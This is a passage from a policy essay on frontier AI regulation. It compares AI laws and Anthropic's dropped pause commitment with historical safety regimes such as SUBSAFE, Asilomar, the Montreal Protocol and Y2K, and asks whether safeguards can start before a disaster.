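| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models | Continuing, with no fixed interval in the Act itself | Law, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Review of the safety framework, and updated reports on the most capable models | At least yearly for the framework, at least every six months for the reports | Choice, though signing helps a developer show that it obeys the Act |
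| Anthropic's risk reports | Published assessment of the risks from its models | Every three to six months | Choice |
| Outside evaluators based inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuing access to the company's work | Continuing | Choice, pledged in September 2026 |

SB 53 regulates timing more strictly than content. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year, and the state can fine the developer up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could meet every deadline while its standards fell, as NASA did with foam. The law at least requires the company to explain each change publicly, which NASA never had to do.

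In California, AB 1405 also proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules to keep them independent. A 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give the developer some protection in court. Neither proposal required developers to hire an auditor or certifier. If several certifiers competed for customers, developers might also choose the most lenient, unless the state revoked the licences of careless ones.

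In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with past disasters and warn about organisations that carry out risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk. They include some current audits and documentation of AI models in this warning, because nobody has shown that these lead to safer outcomes. They recommend examining the whole organisation, including its deadlines and incentives, and giving safety staff senior positions. They reject much of the debate about catastrophic risk from future AI, but their criticism applies at least as strongly to audits for that risk, because an auditor who checks that a developer ran its own tests would learn little about a danger those tests do not cover.

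### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Voluntary safety commitments can change quickly. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of danger until it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped this promise. It no longer commits to pausing in cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

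Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if the others carried on. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, and that a single company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards without government help.

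The argument about competitors is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. By 2026 the company had much more to lose by pausing development. The new policy adds a regular public report on risk, and a developer that admits it would not pause may be more honest than one that makes a promise it would break. Even so, the commitment lasted less than two and a half years, shorter than the rise in insurance after a flood. The company changed it because keeping it had become burdensome, much as Congress did with the stress tests, and not because anyone at Anthropic had forgotten its purpose.

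Laws can change too, but their opponents have to win a vote or a lawsuit in public, while a company can rewrite its own policy in a private meeting. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws.

### Designs that resist erosion

A fixed schedule is the easiest protection to write into law but the weakest on its own. NASA reviewed every flight and the Fed tested banks on time, yet neither schedule was enough to prevent failure. A schedule mainly keeps a routine from lapsing unnoticed, because anyone who wants to end it has to do so openly. The interval also has to match how fast the danger changes. Silicon Valley Bank had outgrown its rules before its first test, and an AI developer can release several models between yearly reviews. A better rule would require a review whenever a developer trains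 a much larger model, and at least once a year.

Separate funding does more to keep safety work going through quiet years. California saved a tiny part of its budget by giving up its mobile hospitals, while Finland's levy and the Dutch Delta Fund protected similar spending from annual budget negotiations. The AI laws are vulnerable to the same budget pressure. California sends developers' reports to its emergency services office, where work on them has to compete with wildfires and earthquakes for staff. New York has given the job to its financial regulator, which already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. Charging AI developers in the same way would let the state keep specialist inspectors when there are few incidents.

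Outside inspectors help if they can look for themselves and stop the work. The teams that criticised NASA in 1999 and 2002 saw the problem but could not stop a launch. The regulator at Davis-Besse could stop work, but for years it relied on what the company told it about the reactor lid. Evaluators based inside Anthropic and OpenAI could see far more than an auditor who reads documents once a year, but the companies invited them and can end the arrangement. The Illinois audits will be harder to end. Their value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the auditor can test models as well as check paperwork.

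The consequence of skipping a routine probably matters most. A submarine without its SUBSAFE certificate stays in port, so its commander needs the inspection more than the inspectors do. A fine of $1 million is trivial to a company that earns billions a month, but the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual revenue, which would be a serious loss even for the largest developers. None of the American state laws makes a developer stop training or withdraw a model because it missed a review.

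A rule that did so would lead companies to press for exceptions, and the more it cost them to stop, the harder they would press. FirstEnergy got an exception even though the regulator knew why it was asking for the inspection. The Navy limits this pressure by keeping the engineers who can waive a requirement separate from the manager who has to deliver the submarine. An AI law could also limit it by setting the consequence in advance, so that a model without a current audit automatically loses its approval and an official who wants to make an exception has to sign for it and publish the reasons.

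## Can these mechanisms start without a disaster?

A law that withdrew a model's approval when its audit lapsed would still need legislators willing to pass it. All three mechanisms have this problem, and it may be their hardest, because most of the well-known examples began after a disaster.

| Mechanism | Started | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson nuclear liability law | 1957 | No major accident at an American commercial reactor |
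| Dutch flood standards | From 1958 | North Sea flood, 1953 |
| SUBSAFE | 1963 | Loss of USS *Thresher*, 1963 |
| NASA's reporting system for pilots | 1976 | TWA crash near Washington, 1974 |
| INPO's inspections of nuclear plants | 1979 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| Superfund liability for polluters | 1980 | Toxic waste at Love Canal, late 1970s |
| Toxics Release Inventory | 1986 | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 |
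| Higher liability for tanker owners | 1990 | *Exxon Valdez* spill, 1989 |
| Texas bonds for every oil operator | 2001 | No single disaster, but many abandoned wells |
| American bank stress tests | 2009 | Financial crisis, 2007–08 |
| China's national air monitors | 2013 | No single disaster, but years of smog |

Eight of the eleven mechanisms followed a disaster, and all of those except the Dutch standards started within about three years of it. Such mechanisms may prolong the attention that follows a disaster but be unable to create it in an industry that has never had one. Prolonging that attention is still valuable, since SUBSAFE has kept the Navy careful about pipe joints for more than sixty years.

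The table probably exaggerates the pattern, because schemes with dramatic origins are more likely to become famous. Texas and China also show that slow harm can be enough to start a scheme if people can see or count it. That doesn't help much with a hazard that does almost no damage before it does an enormous amount. The better test is whether anyone has set up a safeguard before the harm it was meant to prevent.

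### Nuclear liability

The timing of the Price-Anderson Act suggests that a liability scheme can start without a disaster. President Eisenhower signed it in September 1957, a month before a fire at the Windscale reactor in England spread radioactive material over the countryside. The pressure for the law came from electricity companies, which refused to build reactors without affordable insurance.

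They could point to a government study published that March, which calculated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. No such accident had happened, but the public had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Congress arranged cover of $560 million, which was 8% of the study's highest estimate of property damage.

The government wanted nuclear plants built, so it and the industry both had a reason to settle liability early. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be large customers or lenders refusing to deal with a developer that had no catastrophe insurance. The 1957 bargain also had narrow effects, since the nuclear industry did not start inspecting itself until after Three Mile Island.

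### The scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the alarm about this work to a telephone call in June 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger microbiologist, called Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of his experiments.

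The worry spread as the technique improved. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until they understood the risks better. The following February about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume under safeguards, with four or five voting against. The next day an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, adopted the agreement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the debate around Boston.

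No engineered microbe had hurt anyone, so this is a strong case of people acting early. But some of the scientists' fear came from events outside genetic engineering. Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". SV40 had contaminated polio vaccine given to several million people, although researchers had found no sign of extra cancer among them. Ordinary germs had also killed laboratory workers. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a 1976 count of 3,921 infections caught in laboratories, about 4.4% of them fatal.

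Money and the threat of outside control also mattered. On the evening before the vote, a law professor described how courts might treat an injured laboratory worker's claim and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over the scientists' research. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves.

Conditions for starting without a disaster were unusually good. Scientists wanted to resume their work, and a few months' delay was a small loss compared with what they hoped to gain. The NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that obeying the guidelines is still a condition of NIH funding and that private companies have followed them voluntarily.

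Berg himself doubted that the method would work again. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), he says that everyone observed the moratorium and that the scientists reached a settlement before permanent opposition had formed. He thought later controversies in biology involved too much commercial interest and too many conflicts over values. His point about commercial interest applies fairly strongly to frontier AI, because developers pay for their own research and no single funder can make them stop.

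The rules stayed largely intact until the end of 1978. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how revised guidelines then suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By 1977 scientists had good reason to think that the weakened laboratory strain they used was unlikely to cause an epidemic, so the change was a response to evidence and not only a decay of attention over time. Berg later counted hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health from the technology. The hazard may never have existed in the form people feared. If so, Asilomar proves that a precaution can start early, but not that starting early saved anyone.

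### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists had proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. It is not quite accurate to remember the treaty, as many people do, as a response to measured ozone loss or as one made easy by ready substitutes.

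Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told the Senate that the treaty was preventive. Benedick (2005), *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. British scientists had reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica in 1985, but most experts treated this ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty, an international panel established that CFCs were to blame.

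*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives the ozone hole a much larger role, calling it a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one. A hole frightened people in a way that a downward trend would not have. The ozone campaign also drew on an actual disaster. In 1986, only weeks after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, an environmental campaigner warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump".

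Both accounts can be true, because something can alarm officials before scientists have explained it. But the negotiations began before the hole was reported. Twenty-eight countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which arranged for research and further talks, in March 1985, two months before the paper on the hole appeared, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. The hole fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event reasonably well, since the definition covers events that reveal coming harm, but governments acted without a death toll.

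DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also stood to gain from restrictions. It had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe report that substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so customers would switch only if governments restricted CFCs. By 1986 DuPont was earning little from CFCs and was better placed than most rivals to make substitutes. Producers admitted they could develop these within about five years, which removed the main objection to a treaty.

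An earlier response to CFCs came closer to action on foresight alone, though the attention did not last. In 1975, a year after the theory appeared and ten years before anyone reported an ozone hole, the American company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other consumer companies followed, and US agencies then moved to phase out most aerosol uses. But public interest faded once spray cans were no longer an issue. The EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, but the proposal stalled, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

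The treaty worked better because its members set up expert panels to review the evidence and revise the limits. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 tons in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Governments did much of this tightening after the proof of 1988, when the treaty was already in place.

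Benedick's testimony also gives reason for caution about relying on a gauge. Chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, and then ozone collapsed. Satellites measured the collapse, but their software rejected the readings because they were so far below what the models predicted.

### A deadline that nobody could move

Many older computers stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Organisations did not have to suffer a disaster to believe in the problem, because engineers knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and they could often test a system by setting its clock forward.

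The US government expected to spend $8.4 billion on the year 2000 problem between 1996 and 2000, and with just over two weeks to go it reported that 99.9% of its most important systems were ready, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). Companies found the work harder than they had expected. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* shows AT&T's estimate rising from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. Six large financial institutions expected to spend more than $2.4 billion in total.

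Fear of lawsuits over the year 2000 computer bug gave companies a reason to fix their systems and a reason to keep quiet about their problems. A firm whose systems failed on a date everybody had known about for years would have had a poor defence in court. But a firm that described its problems openly might be giving evidence to future opponents, and in early 1998 many listed companies were still telling investors very little. That year Congress passed a law limiting the use of companies' statements about their readiness against them in court. The law addressed, before any harm had occurred, the same conflict between liability and candour that van der Merwe and colleagues describe for AI developers.

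Little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. Critics noticed that countries which had spent much less on the Y2K bug also had few serious failures, and concluded that Americans had wasted money. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, replied that the press had underreported trouble abroad because people were embarrassed to admit it, according to *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* in the Deseret News. He may be right, but problems small enough to hide do not show that all the American spending was necessary.

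Of the mechanisms that started early, the Y2K effort depended least on a disaster elsewhere. It also ended on schedule. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the president's council closed about a month later, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reports. Closing them was sensible because the danger had passed. AI has no such fixed date, only forecasts, and any year a forecaster names could be wrong.

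### A comet hits another planet

The search for dangerous asteroids began after a close pass in March 1989, when an asteroid a few hundred metres wide came within twice the Moon's distance from Earth. Astronomers noticed it only afterwards. The following year, Congress asked NASA to study the threat. In 1992 scientists proposed a survey, but it attracted little money.

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter while astronomers watched, leaving dark marks as wide as the Earth. Within days, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA how it could find most of the large asteroids that might hit our planet. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of those at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late.

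The disaster that prompted action here was real, but it happened on Jupiter and hurt nobody. It worked as a warning partly because the physics of impacts is the same on both planets, so nobody could argue that it was irrelevant to Earth. The search for asteroids was also cheap, and no industry had profits from asteroids to protect.

In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline, and the space telescope intended to find most of the rest had still not launched in 2026. The law imposed no penalty for missing the date. But astronomers can estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered, so anyone can see how far behind the search is. Nobody can similarly estimate how many unknown ways an AI system might fail.

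### Do the AI laws count?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI before any AI catastrophe, so it is not literally true that legislators never act first. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the technology widely familiar. Rapid progress in AI and warnings from scientists created some of the pressure to legislate that casualties would have created.

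The laws are much weaker as restraints, since the American ones mostly require disclosure and none makes a developer stop if it misses a review. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The version California enacted requires less. The record so far fits a weaker form of the pessimistic view, in which legislators can agree on disclosure before a disaster but leave expensive obligations until after one.

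A disaster does not guarantee a strong law either. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed a steamboat safety act that summer, but it was weak. It required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and judges around the country appointed the inspectors. Congress added detailed standards in 1852, a month after at least seventy people died in the loss of the *Henry Clay*. It did not set up a central inspection service until 1871, 33 years after the first act and six years after an estimated 1,700 people died on the *Sultana*.

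The Vienna Convention was also weak, since it did not require any country to cut its use of CFCs. But it gave a United Nations agency the job of negotiating a further agreement, and governments signed one thirty months later. The AI laws could be strengthened too, or they could stay weak. California's has a small advantage because a state department must recommend updates to its main definitions every year. This reopens the subject, although only on the question of whom the law covers.

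### Borrowing someone else's disaster

People who favour these mechanisms can answer the table of founding dates by arguing that one industry's disaster can teach the others. The Navy created SUBSAFE after losing the submarine *Thresher*, and any organisation can now copy the programme without suffering a similar loss. On this view, AI developers can apply what the nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island without having a comparable accident themselves.

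*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including Trout's 2024 proposal. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, changes quickly, and comes largely from private companies, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts many of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers concepts to work with, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are reasonable grounds for studying nuclear history, but they give little support to the claim that a copied institution would work.

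Safety rules copied from another field do sometimes work. At Asilomar, the group of virus experts proposed that most of the National Cancer Institute's existing safety rules for tumour viruses also apply to recombinant DNA. The hazard was similar, and many of the same people worked in both fields, so they understood what the rules were for.

Copying the form of an institution is easier than copying what made people use it. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two schemes for sharing information about danger. One collects anonymous aviation incident reports through an independent non-profit, and CSIS credits it with significantly improving safety. The other, a US government scheme for sharing cyber threats, signed up many companies, but an official review in 2020 found that few had contributed anything useful.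 A similar scheme for AI would have to remove companies' fear of punishment or embarrassment, as NASA's scheme did for pilots.

The more serious difficulty is that industries have often not adopted a good model until they had a disaster of their own. INPO was inspecting American reactors from 1980, and any country could have joined a similar arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency began sending review teams in 1982, but only to plants whose governments invited them. Operators around the world formed their own version of INPO in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Offshore oil companies had INPO's example for three decades but did not create an industry safety centre until 2011, the year after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers.

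The US rail regulator also adapted NASA's system for pilots, launching a version for train crews in 2007. Some passenger railways took part, but the big freight companies mostly stayed out. In February 2023, a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Within a month, all seven of the big freight companies had promised to join, but by the middle of 2024 only two had begun, with limited trials.

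In each of these cases, an industry copied a design that came out of another industry's disaster, but only after a disaster of its own gave it a motive. The exceptions had other motives. Reactor builders wanted insurance, biologists wanted to resume their experiments, DuPont wanted a market for its new chemicals, and everyone with a computer faced the same deadline. AI developers have plenty of designs to copy. Their strongest motives for doing so are probably their own breaches in 2026, though these did little damage, and the wish of some large customers and investors to avoid paying for any damage.
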